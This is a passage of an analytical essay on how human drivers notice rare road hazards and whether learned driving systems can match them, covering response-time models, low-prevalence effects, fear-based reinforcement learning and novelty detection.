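The third premise of the argument is that people cope with rare situations partly because they notice what is odd. In the usual account, noticing starts with an expectation. The driver behind the pickup truck expects the sofa to stay where it is, though she probably never puts this into words. When the sofa shifts, the movement contradicts her expectation, draws her attention and prompts a response. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to respond to such events and how often they miss them, and the two measures give rather different impressions of human ability.

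### Response times and prior beliefs

Traffic engineers have traditionally treated a driver's response as a process with a typical duration. The National Academies' handbook for road-safety staff, *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), divides it into detection, identification, decision and response. Response time is usually measured from when an object enters the driver's view to when she begins to brake or steer. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) summarises the best-known estimates, which come from a review by Green (2000). Drivers took about 0.7 seconds to brake for an event they fully expected, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering their path. Summala objected, also in 2000, that drivers respond to surprises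 within a second if the situation is urgent enough.

In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo went further and rejected fixed response times for real traffic. One of their two reasons is that response times vary too much with the situation. In four simulator studies in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. The fastest group was following 1.3 seconds behind the other vehicle, and the slowest 2.5 seconds behind.

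The other reason is that traffic often provides no clear moment from which to time a driver's response. A driver on a main road may see a car approaching from a side road long before it poses any danger, and become alarmed only when it fails to slow down. Brake lights are similarly ambiguous. The driver behind expects them when a car nears a red light, but they are a surprise on an open motorway with no traffic ahead.

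In the Waymo model, the driver starts with a belief, for example that the car ahead will keep going. Observations that don't fit this belief well count as evidence against it, and she brakes or swerves when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. A lower threshold would make her brake sooner, but also more often for no reason. If the car ahead brakes hard, the evidence builds up quickly, so she responds quickly.

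To apply the model to real events, analysts watch a recording and mark two moments. T₁ is the first surprising sign, and T₂ is the point at which the danger should be plain. From 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, all involving unimpaired drivers with their eyes on the road, the researchers obtained

response time ≈ 0.63 + 0.47 × (T₂ − T₁)

with all times in seconds. A danger that is plain at once gets a response after 0.63 seconds, and one that takes two seconds to become plain gets a response after about 1.6. The formula explained 62% of the variation among the four simulator averages. For the slowest group, it predicted 2.36 seconds instead of 3.16. Waymo has used the model to set a benchmark for its own cars, based on how an attentive human driver would respond.

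### Looming

When a driver closes in on something directly ahead, much of the evidence comes from looming, the growth of the object's image as it gets nearer. An object of width w at distance d fills a visual angle θ of roughly w/d. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

θ′ ≈ wv/d²

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) approaches a two-metre-wide sofa lying in the road. At 200 metres, the sofa's image grows by 0.00125 radians per second. The rate quadruples each time the distance halves, reaching 0.005 at 100 metres and 0.02 at 50 metres. Engström and colleagues assume that drivers cannot see growth slower than 0.005 radians per second. The driver may well see the sofa from further away, but on this assumption she could not tell from looming that she was closing in on it until she was 100 metres away, four seconds before impact.

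Dividing the rate of growth by the angle itself gives

θ′/θ ≈ v/d

which is one divided by the time left before a collision. The width has dropped out. A driver can therefore judge how urgent the situation is from the image alone, without knowing the object's size, distance or speed.

Markkula and colleagues calculated this ratio for real drivers of cars, trucks and buses, using recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes with the vehicle in front. Some drivers had looked away and only looked back when the ratio was already 0.2 per second or more, meaning a collision was at most about five seconds away. Of the 142 such drivers whose braking could be timed, 141 began to brake within a second, and the average delay was 0.42 seconds. Reactions varied more among the 122 drivers who were watching the road as the danger grew: 20 braked before the ratio reached 0.2, 80 braked within a second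 afterwards, and 22 braked later than that.

This regularity weakens the argument for world models a little. A driver who brakes because an image is growing too fast needs hardly any understanding of how the scene will develop. Across the four simulator studies, a rule based only on looming explained 73% of the variation, slightly more than the surprise formula did. The comparison cannot show which account is right, because the surprise formula also uses looming to determine when the danger from a vehicle ahead has become plain. The two accounts differ more at junctions, where a driver who knows the rules can tell that something is wrong when a car fails to slow down.

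*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that does rely on prediction. It estimates the other car's position from the size and growth of that car's image, then generates many paths the car might take. At first it favours paths that obey the rules of the road, but it stops doing so when the other car starts to break them. Surprise builds up as the simulated driver's current plan looks more and more likely to end badly, and when the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

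The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car cuts across their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car that pulls out from the right without giving way. The model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. This is good evidence that prediction and surprise are enough to produce human-like responses, though people might produce the same behaviour in another way. The researchers also wrote the relevant traffic rule into the model separately for each situation, whereas a driver facing a sofa in the road has no such rule on which to base her expectations.

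### The cost of half a second

Suppose that a car is travelling at 25 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and that it can brake at 7 m/s². Its speed on impact is

√(v² − 2ad)

where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left for braking. If the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at √(625 − 560), or about 8 m/s. If it brakes half a second later, it has already used up 12.5 metres, and it hits at √(625 − 385), or about 15.5 m/s. The half-second nearly doubles the speed of the impact and multiplies its energy by 3.7. After a delay of 1.25 seconds, Green's figure for an unexpected but common event, the car would still be doing more than 22 m/s.

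A driver can save some of this time by braking before she knows what the object is. She can start as soon as she sees something large in her lane, work out whether it is a sofa or a sheet of plastic while the car slows, and release the brake if it is plastic. If she is unsure about the object and a car is close behind, a sensible first response might be only to lift off the accelerator.

The traditional sequence puts identification before decision. A conference presentation, *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization* (Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that order. Its title indicates that people can classify a scene as hazardous as quickly as they can assign it to an ordinary category. This suggests that they need not finish naming things before they can tell that something is wrong, although equal speed does not show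 that they sense the hazard first.

### Hazards in a single glimpse

People typically need less than half a second to see that a road scene is dangerous. MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which 49 people watched snippets of dashcam video and pressed a brake pedal if they saw a hazard or an accelerator if they did not. The hazards included moose running into the road and objects falling off trucks. The snippets got shorter after each correct answer and longer after each wrong one, which allowed the researchers to find the viewing time each person needed. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 to choose which way to steer around it, while those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605. These figures are the lengths of video people needed to see, and moving a foot or turning the wheel takes additional time.

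About half of the videos in that collection contained a hazard, a far higher rate than in ordinary driving. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested what happens when hazards are rare. Psychologists already knew about the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching luggage X-rays for weapons or medical images for signs of disease miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

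The researchers used 333-millisecond clips, about one and a half times as long as the 228 milliseconds that people of similar age had needed on average to detect hazards reliably in an earlier test. Each clip ended just before the driver who recorded it began to react, because a sudden swerve of the camera would have given the hazard away. In the first experiment, 16 licensed drivers each completed two sessions on different days. In one session, 220 of the 440 clips contained a hazard, and in the other only 20 of 500 did. After every answer, the screen showed whether it was correct.

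The participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% did. Fourteen of the 16 people missed a larger share in the session with few hazards. Participants also raised fewer false alarms in that session, in 1.4% of the safe clips compared with 8.6%.

Four further experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Participants | Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed |
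|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 16 | 50% / 4% | 18.2% / 39.7% |
| No feedback after answers | 16 | 50% / 4% | 23.6% / 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16 | 50% / 4% | 16.1% / 25.6% |
| Chance to correct each answer | 16 | 50% / 4% | 18.0% / 34.1% |
| Rarer hazards, half the group briefed | 32 | 10% / 1% | 36.6% / 56.9% |

Letting people correct their answers hardly helped, so most of the misses were not accidental responses. At a prevalence of 1%, people missed more than half of the hazards, although each person saw only five in that session, so a single miss changed their score by 20 percentage points. Half of the people in that experiment had read a warning that observers often miss rare events and been told to look out for them, but this made no significant difference.

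The effect depended heavily on feedback. Without it, people missed 3 in 100 more hazards when hazards were rare, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, probably because they had no way of learning how rare the hazards were. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, later reanalysed the data using ratings of how dangerous each clip looked, and found a small effect even without feedback. Drivers on the road do get feedback, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that most of it is noticing afterwards that they did not need to brake, which may make them slower to respond when they do.

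### A shift of criterion

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for these misses. Suppose that every clip gives the viewer some impression of danger. The impression is stronger on average when there is a hazard, but an ordinary clip can look alarming and a hazardous one harmless, so the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the ranges lie. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression at which the viewer starts to answer "hazard". Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of hazards reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of safe clips reported as hazards):

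d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A higher c means the viewer demands more evidence before reporting a hazard.

In the first experiment, d′ was 2.31 when hazards were frequent and 2.53 when they were rare, which was not a significant difference. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. People could tell dangerous scenes from safe ones about equally well in both conditions, but they were less willing to call a scene dangerous when hazards were rare.

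This shift was not foolish. For a viewer with hazard probability p, the criterion that makes errors least costly overall is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

Anyone who wants to be right as often as possible should be reluctant to report rare things. If both errors count equally and d′ is 2.5, the optimal criterion c* is 0 at a prevalence of 50% and about 1.3 at 4%. The participants, whose screen treated the two errors alike, shifted their criterion slightly less than that.

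On the road, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually causes only a short delay. If a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 4% prevalence would return to 0. Drivers probably don't adjust in this way. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier work in which costs and rewards moved people's criteria less than prevalence did, and note that medical experts continue to miss rare abnormalities despite the stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a laboratory study, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Song and Wolfe found that people missed even the most dangerous-looking hazards more often when hazards were rare.

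### Drivers who are busy driving

Simulator studies of driving have produced similar results to studies using video clips. Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014), in *Safety in numbers*, had people look out for motorcycles and buses as they drove. Half of them met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Both groups detected the common vehicle sooner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* (2014), drivers travelling at 60 km/h had about three more seconds to respond to motorcycles when these were common, and 4.4 more seconds to respond to buses when those were common. Buses are large, yet drivers still detected them later when they were rare, so size alone does not prevent late detection. However, the drivers were searching for vehicles rather than reacting to emergencies, and a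 delay in reporting a distant bus need not be dangerous.

Drivers can also miss things in plain view because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Saryazdi, Bak and Campos (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults*, put 64 people in a full-sized car surrounded by screens. They had to judge whether the car would fit between two rows of parked vehicles, then drive between the rows or around them. A bus shelter stood just before the parked vehicles, sometimes with a person in it and sometimes with a picture of a person on an advertisement. When the researchers first tested recognition after a drive, 38% of those who had passed a person failed to pick that person out from four images, and 82% of those who had passed an advertisement failed to recognise the figure on it. On a final drive without the parked vehicles,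 everybody recognised the figure.

The people in the shelter never stepped into the road, so ignoring them did no harm, and a driver may see someone and forget them moments later. *How your mindset can cause a traffic accident* (Jarrett, 2007) describes another simulator experiment, by Most and Astur, in which drivers had to avoid a collision. Following either blue or yellow arrows, 56 people drove through a town until, at the tenth crossroads, a blue or yellow motorcycle swerved into their path. When its colour differed from that of the arrows, drivers braked 186 milliseconds later on average and 36% hit it, compared with 7% when the colours matched. With about 28 people in each group, that is roughly ten collisions against two, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the colour of the arrows, though irrelevant to the hazard, affected whether drivers avoided a motorcycle directly in front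 of them.

### From clips to the road

A driver who misses a hazard at first usually gets another look, unlike someone watching a 333-millisecond clip. If she missed 40% of hazards in one glimpse and each glimpse were independent, she would miss only about 6% after three. Glimpses are surely not independent, since a driver who has dismissed an object once may dismiss it again. But the object's image keeps growing, and at some point the evidence will meet even a strict criterion. On the road, the low-prevalence effect may therefore lead to late responses more often than to no response. At 25 m/s, a car travels about eight metres during each extra third of a second of delay.

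The clips also leave out most of what happens before a hazard appears. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, viewers marked where they expected a hazard to develop. Their predictions converged most between two seconds and half a second before the hazard developed, and they tended to choose the places where other drivers had looked while watching the same videos. A driver who sees a child beside a parked van can slow down or cover the brake before there is an emergency. Kosovicheva and colleagues report that a longer lead-in makes little difference to whether people detect a hazard that is already visible, but it could still help a driver to be looking in the right place when the hazard emerges.

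Longer clips produce better results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), 46 young drivers watched videos of one to five seconds and correctly placed the hazard on the left or right more than 90% of the time. But guessing would have been right half the time, and the participants knew that every video contained a hazard, whereas drivers on an ordinary trip don't know that one is coming.

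In other respects, the clip experiments may overstate how well drivers notice hazards. The participants had nothing to do except look for them. Even at a prevalence of 1%, they saw about ten hazards an hour, whereas most real drives contain no collision or near-collision. If the criterion keeps rising as hazards become rarer, it should be higher still on the road, unless the fear of a crash holds it down. No experiment has measured the net effect of these influences, and a study with realistic rates would need an enormous number of hours for each hazard.

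The recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed come closest to showing how drivers react in practice. Among drivers who looked at the road at some point before the crash or near-crash, 96% braked. That figure is too high, because analysts identify near-crashes partly by the driver's sharp evasive manoeuvre and would rarely include drivers who did nothing. For crashes alone, the figure was 90%. The researchers also excluded 11 drivers still looking away at the critical moment. All of these events involved a vehicle ahead, which is a familiar hazard even when it brakes unexpectedly, so the results are little evidence of how drivers react to unusual hazards such as sofas or horses.

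The third premise holds only in a weaker form. Drivers watching the road nearly always respond to a large object closing fast, and looming alone may explain this. They respond much less reliably when the evidence is brief or ambiguous or when another task occupies them, and even less reliably when the hazard is rare. How people notice hazards is therefore a poor guide to how a car should. A car's cameras can watch in every direction without tiring, and its engineers can choose the threshold at which it slows for something odd. They have to choose it deliberately, because training a network to minimize average error tends to make it less likely to report rare hazards, as feedback did to participants in the clip experiments.

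## Fear as a warning and as a training signal

Fear might counteract drivers' reluctance to report rare hazards if a frightening object made them react on less evidence. It could act as an alarm that interrupts whatever the driver is doing and makes her slow down at once. Fear can also help a driver learn from a crash that did not happen. The driver behind the pickup truck may stop well short of the sofa, but her heart pounds, and for months afterwards she keeps further back from badly loaded trucks. Pure imitation learning gives a network no comparable signal, because training treats the recording of a narrow escape like any other.

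### Value functions and the teenage driver

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described fear's teaching role more generally in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Patel had asked how a teenager can learn to drive without an external teacher rewarding each correct action. Sutskever answered that teenagers have a value function. They sense immediately how badly they are driving and how unsure they are, and they correct themselves. He said they are ready to drive after ten hours.

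In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things will go from a given state onwards. It is the expected sum of future rewards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the current state; r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each future step; and E is the average over possible futures. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Sutskever's example is chess, where a player who loses a piece knows she has blundered without having to finish the game.

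For a driver, suppose that a crash counts as −100, that nothing else counts, and that γ is close enough to 1 to make no practical difference. V(s) is then −100 times the probability of a crash. If a car at a safe distance behind the truck has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, its value is −0.1. If moving up close raises the chance to one in twenty, the value falls to −5. Training can use the difference:

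δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. Nothing has happened yet, so r is 0 and δ is about −4.9. This negative number makes the network less likely to move up close again. Without a value function, it would have to wait for an actual crash, which follows only once in twenty times.

A network can learn these values from crashes, or designers can fix what counts as bad in advance, as in LeCun's intrinsic cost. Sutskever suspects that evolution hardcoded something similar in people. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. To Sutskever, this suggested that emotions adjust the human value function in some important way. He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they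 are simple, though he admits that hunger is a poor guide where food is abundant. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence, especially about how people behave in danger, since the problems he described involved everyday and financial decisions.

Sutskever also suggested that evolution may have given people exceptionally good vision, which would help explain why teenagers learn to drive so fast. He believes that at five, when he had seen little of the world, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He doubts that evolution explains how quickly people learn mathematics or programming, because those skills are too recent, but driving depends heavily on sight. Good vision may therefore help a teenager learn to drive in ten hours as much as her value function does.

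He added that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. A car that learns more slowly crashes more often while it learns, which does little harm in a simulator but is unacceptable on a road.

The interview was mostly about language models, and Sutskever offered no driving data. The teenager in his example also gets more help than he acknowledges, since learners usually have an instructor or a parent beside them. Newly licensed drivers crash more often than experienced ones, so whatever sense of danger they start with is incomplete.

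### Fear in human drivers

Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so a sensor on the hand can detect a driver's arousal within seconds. In a 1964 study, D. H. Taylor recorded these skin responses on many types of road and found that they came at about the same rate per minute on all of them. This is consistent with people slowing down on dangerous roads until they feel no more tense than elsewhere. In a 2013 laboratory study, Kinnear and colleagues showed people films of driving hazards. Experienced drivers were more likely than novices to produce a skin response as the hazard developed.

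The difference between novices and experienced drivers suggests that people learn much of their fear of road hazards from driving, which is also how a network would have to learn it. If this fear were a general ability that people bring to their first lesson, novices should show it too. However, skin responses do not establish cause. The experienced drivers may have recognised the hazard first and felt tense as a result.

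Song and Wolfe's reanalysis, which found that the low-prevalence effect applies even to hazards that look dangerous, also measured how much looking dangerous helps viewers detect them. Forty-eight licensed drivers rated nearly 1,400 clips on a slider from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). For each of the five detection experiments, Song and Wolfe then calculated the rating at which viewers reported a hazard half the time. When viewers got feedback after every answer, this threshold was 0.30 higher if hazards were rare, a large shift on this scale.

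Song and Wolfe also sorted the hazards into four equal groups by danger rating. In the same experiment, rarity raised the share of missed hazards by 32 percentage points in the least dangerous-looking group and by 12 points in the most dangerous-looking one. Even in that last group, rarity at least doubled the share missed. The other four experiments also found increases of 4 to 12 points for the most dangerous-looking hazards, but none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Each person saw only about five such hazards in a session where hazards were rare, so the experiments could easily have missed a real effect.

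Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand. When people could correct their answers, rarity had a significantly smaller effect on the most dangerous-looking hazards than on the least dangerous-looking ones. Song and Wolfe point out that a similar slip on the road could make a driver press the accelerator instead of the brake. The clips are also a weak test of fear, because people watching a video on a computer are not at risk.

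People seem to adjust how much fear guides them. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues compared simulated decision-makers and found that fear worked best when its influence shrank as the surroundings became more predictable. A fixed level of fear gave a worse balance between staying safe and getting things done. They then had people in virtual reality approach or retreat from objects that could give a mild electric shock. The model with adjustable fear best explained people's choices and reaction times. For a car, this suggests an alarm that becomes more sensitive in unfamiliar surroundings.

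### A reward trained on drivers' pulses

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) tried to copy the human alarm directly into software. Their method relies on the pulse in the fingertip, which weakens when a person is startled or anxious because the body diverts blood to the muscles and vital organs. They asked two men and two women, aged 31 to 37, to drive through a simulated maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. In one recorded stretch, a driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

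McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the image the driver was seeing. They then used its output as a reward for a simulated car that was learning to drive:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task and r̃ is the predicted pulse strength, which is high when a human driver would be calm. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In separate tests, the task was to go fast, to get far from the start, or to reach a goal. A crash ended the attempt and carried a 10-point penalty.

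The car learned faster on all three tasks, and went longer between crashes, with a mixture of the two rewards than with the task reward alone. A λ of about 0.25 worked well. When λ was 0, so that only calm was rewarded, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. In a further test, the pulse reward faded as training went on, with λ = 1 − 1/N in the Nth attempt. On the speed task, the car then went longer between crashes than with a fixed λ of 0.25. Here the fear signal was most useful early in training and could be phased out later.

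It is less clear that the network learned anything specific to fear. The main results used the pulse of the driver whose responses it predicted worst, with a typical error of 0.19. McDuff and Kapoor compared this with the error of random guesses, which was 0.15 larger. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The network may still have ranked the scenes correctly, which matters more for a reward than the exact level, and the other drivers' networks gave similar results. But a simple cue such as closeness to a wall could produce such a ranking.

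McDuff and Kapoor tested that possibility by replacing the pulse reward with 1 − e^(−distance to the wall), and the car did worse. However, this formula is a weak comparison because it ignores speed. Also, if the distance is in metres, it reaches 0.95 three metres from the wall and barely changes beyond that. A reward based on the time left before a collision would have been a more demanding test.

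*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019), a follow-up, is closer to the dispute about imitation. The researchers first trained a network to copy a human driver's steering in a maze. On its own, the network crashed 38 times in 2,000 seconds of driving. When the predicted pulse also influenced each steering choice, serving as a warning during driving, the network crashed 23 times, and the average time before a crash rose from 53 to 88 seconds. The researchers also trained a signal on the smiles of five people exploring the maze, and with that signal the car crashed 27 times. The difference between 23 and 27 crashes could be chance. Predicting enjoyment worked about as well as predicting stress, so the benefit may come from adding any sensible second signal to the steering choice.

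A more recent system takes its warning from passengers. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured passengers' brain activity with sensors that shine light through the skull, as HealthDay's *Passengers brain signals may help self driving cars make safer choices* reported in December 2025. When the signals indicated stress, the car switched to more cautious driving. Because the system relies on human fear instead of replacing it, it cannot help an empty driverless taxi on its way to pick someone up.

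### Fear as predicted harm and uncertainty

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives fear from predictions, with no human signal. According to their university's summary, NTU's *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), the learner's fear depends on the harm it expects and on how uncertain it is. A car can therefore be "afraid" of a truck it expects to pull out, or of an object whose next movement it cannot predict.

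The learner finds things to fear by imagining them. The researchers' code page, TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, calls this adversarial imagination. During training, one part of the system, the protagonist, tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total fear below a limit. Another part, the adversary, tries to make that fear as large as it can. The protagonist therefore practises against bad developments that ordinary traffic would seldom produce. When it compares actions, it subtracts fear from the usual estimate of value:

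score(s, a) = Q(s, a) − fear(s, a)

Q(s, a) is like V(s), except that it assumes the car first takes action a.

The researchers trained the learner in a traffic simulator on four types of junction without traffic lights and on one longer route. They reported that it outperformed the other learning systems they tried and did about as well as 30 certified human drivers in several dangerous situations. NTU adds that it collided less often than the human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane, but gives no figures. That result may reflect faster reactions more than fear, because a cut-in is a familiar hazard that demands a quick response, and software doesn't need the half-second a person takes to move a foot to the brake.

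He and colleagues modelled their design on the amygdala, which many neuroscientists have regarded as the brain's centre for fear. Dartmouth's *The Brain’s Primitive ‘Fear Center’ Is Actually a Sophisticated Mediator* (2026) describes a study that challenges this view, in which the amygdala helped the brain choose between competing strategies for learning and decision-making. If the older view is out of date, the design may still work well, but the biology is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

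Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object instead to the engineering of the 2023 learner, arguing that its fear depends only on the current state and not on what an action will lead to. Two similar-looking scenes would produce similar fear even if the neighbouring car meant to go straight in one and to turn across the road in the other. Their system predicts several steps of interaction with the surrounding vehicles and derives fear from the result. When fear is mild, a policy for ordinary driving weighs reward against it. When fear is strong, an emergency policy takes over and restricts the car to actions it classifies as safe. In their simulations, this system succeeded more often than earlier ones and took less time.

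Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give the clearest formula for fear:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

A world model, here a group of networks trained to predict the next state, supplies both terms of F. The first, ĉ, is the predicted probability of a safety violation such as a collision. The second, σ̂, is the model's uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. If F exceeds a threshold, an expert briefly takes control, and the learner afterwards imitates what the expert did. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained network.

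The threshold depends on how well the world model has been predicting:

τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ rises from 0 to 1 as recent predictions get worse. Hu and colleagues call this prediction error "curiosity". *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, by some of the same researchers, had already paired fear and curiosity. Suppose the model gives a sofa on a truck only a 10% chance of causing a violation, but its uncertainty, σ̂, is high at 0.7. With β at 0.5, fear is 0.4. If the thresholds run from 0.3 to 0.6, the car drives on when its recent predictions have been good and hands over control when they have been poor.

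The study also tested the 2023 learner against SAC and TD3, two standard reinforcement learning methods. The researchers took 500 short traffic recordings from Waymo and made a harder version of each, in which other vehicles made dangerous moves such as cutting in. They set aside 100 of the recordings for the final test.

| Learner | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Average speed, dangerous traffic |
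|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.4 m/s |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 8.5 m/s |
| He and colleagues | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.1 m/s |
| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.9 m/s |

Both fear-based learners crashed much less often than the two standard ones and drove only slightly more slowly. All four still drove very badly, and even the best crashed in about one in eleven short scenes of normal traffic. The results therefore offer some evidence of how the methods compare in a small experiment, but almost none about cars ready for the road.

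Hu and colleagues also tried their method on a small wheeled robot indoors, at less than half a metre per second. The robot reached its goal in all 80 runs, past walls, gaps and a moving obstacle. No one appears to have tested a fear-based learner of this type in a full-sized car in traffic.

### Fear and the ordinary collision penalty

The experiments only partly show that fear is more than a new name for punishing collisions. In the tests on Waymo's recordings, the basic reward subtracted 1 point for a collision and added points for progress along the road. If progress was measured in metres, the penalty for a crash offset no more than one metre of progress, though the car also lost whatever progress it could no longer make. Hu and colleagues' learner had an additional penalty, large enough that no course of action ending in a violation could score higher than a safe one. Some of its advantage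 over SAC and TD3 probably comes from that penalty.

In one test, Hu and colleagues trained each learner on a long route for 1,000 attempts and then switched it to another. After the switch, ordinary reinforcement learning and the 2023 fear-based learner both had more collisions and ran more red lights. Hu and colleagues' learner got worse by much less and recovered faster, but it had help from an expert that had already trained on the new route and took over in response to the learner's fear signal.

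The robot trials help estimate how much the expert contributed. SAC reached the goal in 47 of the 80 runs. HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections without any fear signal, reached it in 70. About two thirds of the improvement from 47 to 80 was therefore possible without a fear signal. The methods differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough estimate.

McDuff and Kapoor's experiment is better evidence that an early warning helps. Their standard learner already lost 10 points for every crash and estimated the value of each action, as SAC and TD3 also do, but it still learned more slowly than the learner with the pulse reward. A learned value function can in principle supply the same early warning, but only after the learner has crashed enough times to show which states lead to crashes. The pulse reward gave the car some of that knowledge at the start, taken from people who had been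 driving for years. This fits Sutskever's remark that a value function mainly saves time.

None of this requires a separate module for fear or an explicit world model. The pulse network outputs a number from a single image, without predicting what will happen next. A network trained end to end by reinforcement learning can use the same layers for steering and for estimating value. Pure imitation learning lacks such a signal, so the fourth premise, that present learned systems lack these abilities, is true of fear only for systems trained entirely by imitation.

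Every version of fear that is learned from data has more trouble with new scenes. The pulse network was trained on one maze, so there is no particular reason to expect it to react to a sofa on a truck. The 2023 learner did poorly when its route changed. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) similarly notes that practice inside a world model does not guarantee safety while the model is inaccurate.

Fear that includes uncertainty looks more promising, because uncertainty about what an object will do can itself trigger a warning. In Hu and colleagues' test, average fear rose immediately after the switch to the new route and fell as the learner adapted. But their formula averages each network's estimate of its own uncertainty and does not measure how much the networks disagree. Networks trained on the same recordings can all be confident and wrong. If they all predict that the sofa will stay on the truck, both terms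 of the formula are small and fear stays low. The threshold drops only after a prediction has failed, when the sofa is already moving, so it doesn't help in time either.

Hu and colleagues concede that the fear signal may be badly calibrated in highly atypical scenes or when sensors fail, so that the expert takes over too late or unnecessarily. Designers can specify in advance how bad a collision is, and that value will hold in any scene, but they can't specify which unfamiliar sights lead to one. The alarm is therefore only as good as the car's ability to predict the collision or to recognise a situation it can't handle.

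## Whether a learned driver can tell that a scene is new

A car that detects when a scene is unlike its training data can slow down before it has identified the problem. The software that does this, called an out-of-distribution detector, computes a single novelty score from the output of the car's sensors or networks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold using ordinary driving because they have few examples of novel scenes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), for instance, uses 100 normal scenes to set a threshold that about 5% of normal readings should exceed.

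There are four main ways to compute the score.

### Disagreement among networks

Engineers can train several networks on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. In familiar scenes, training pushes all of them towards the same answer. In unfamiliar scenes nothing does, so their answers should drift apart. For networks that assign probabilities to labels, a common measure is

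disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread evenly over many answers. Suppose two networks look at an object in the road. If one is certain that it is a sofa and the other is certain that it is a box, their disagreement is 1 bit. If both give each answer a 50% chance, their disagreement is zero, although neither knows what the object is.

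Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) correctly, disagreement between the networks misclassified 79% of the other group on average, compared with 62% for a single network's uncertainty. Each network was already unsure about most unfamiliar images, which left little room for confident disagreement. Disagreement did best on images selected because they had made a network wrongly confident. Averaging another measure of uncertainty over the five networks gave the best overall score, but still misclassified 43%.

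Disagreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and Hu and colleagues' fear signal has the same weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) argues that networks trained on the same data learn similar internal features, even when their random starting points differ. If all five networks have learned that a red light means stop, all five may brake for a lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site.

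### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training set. Many such models can also calculate the likelihood of a given image, so an unlikely image should be an unfamiliar one.

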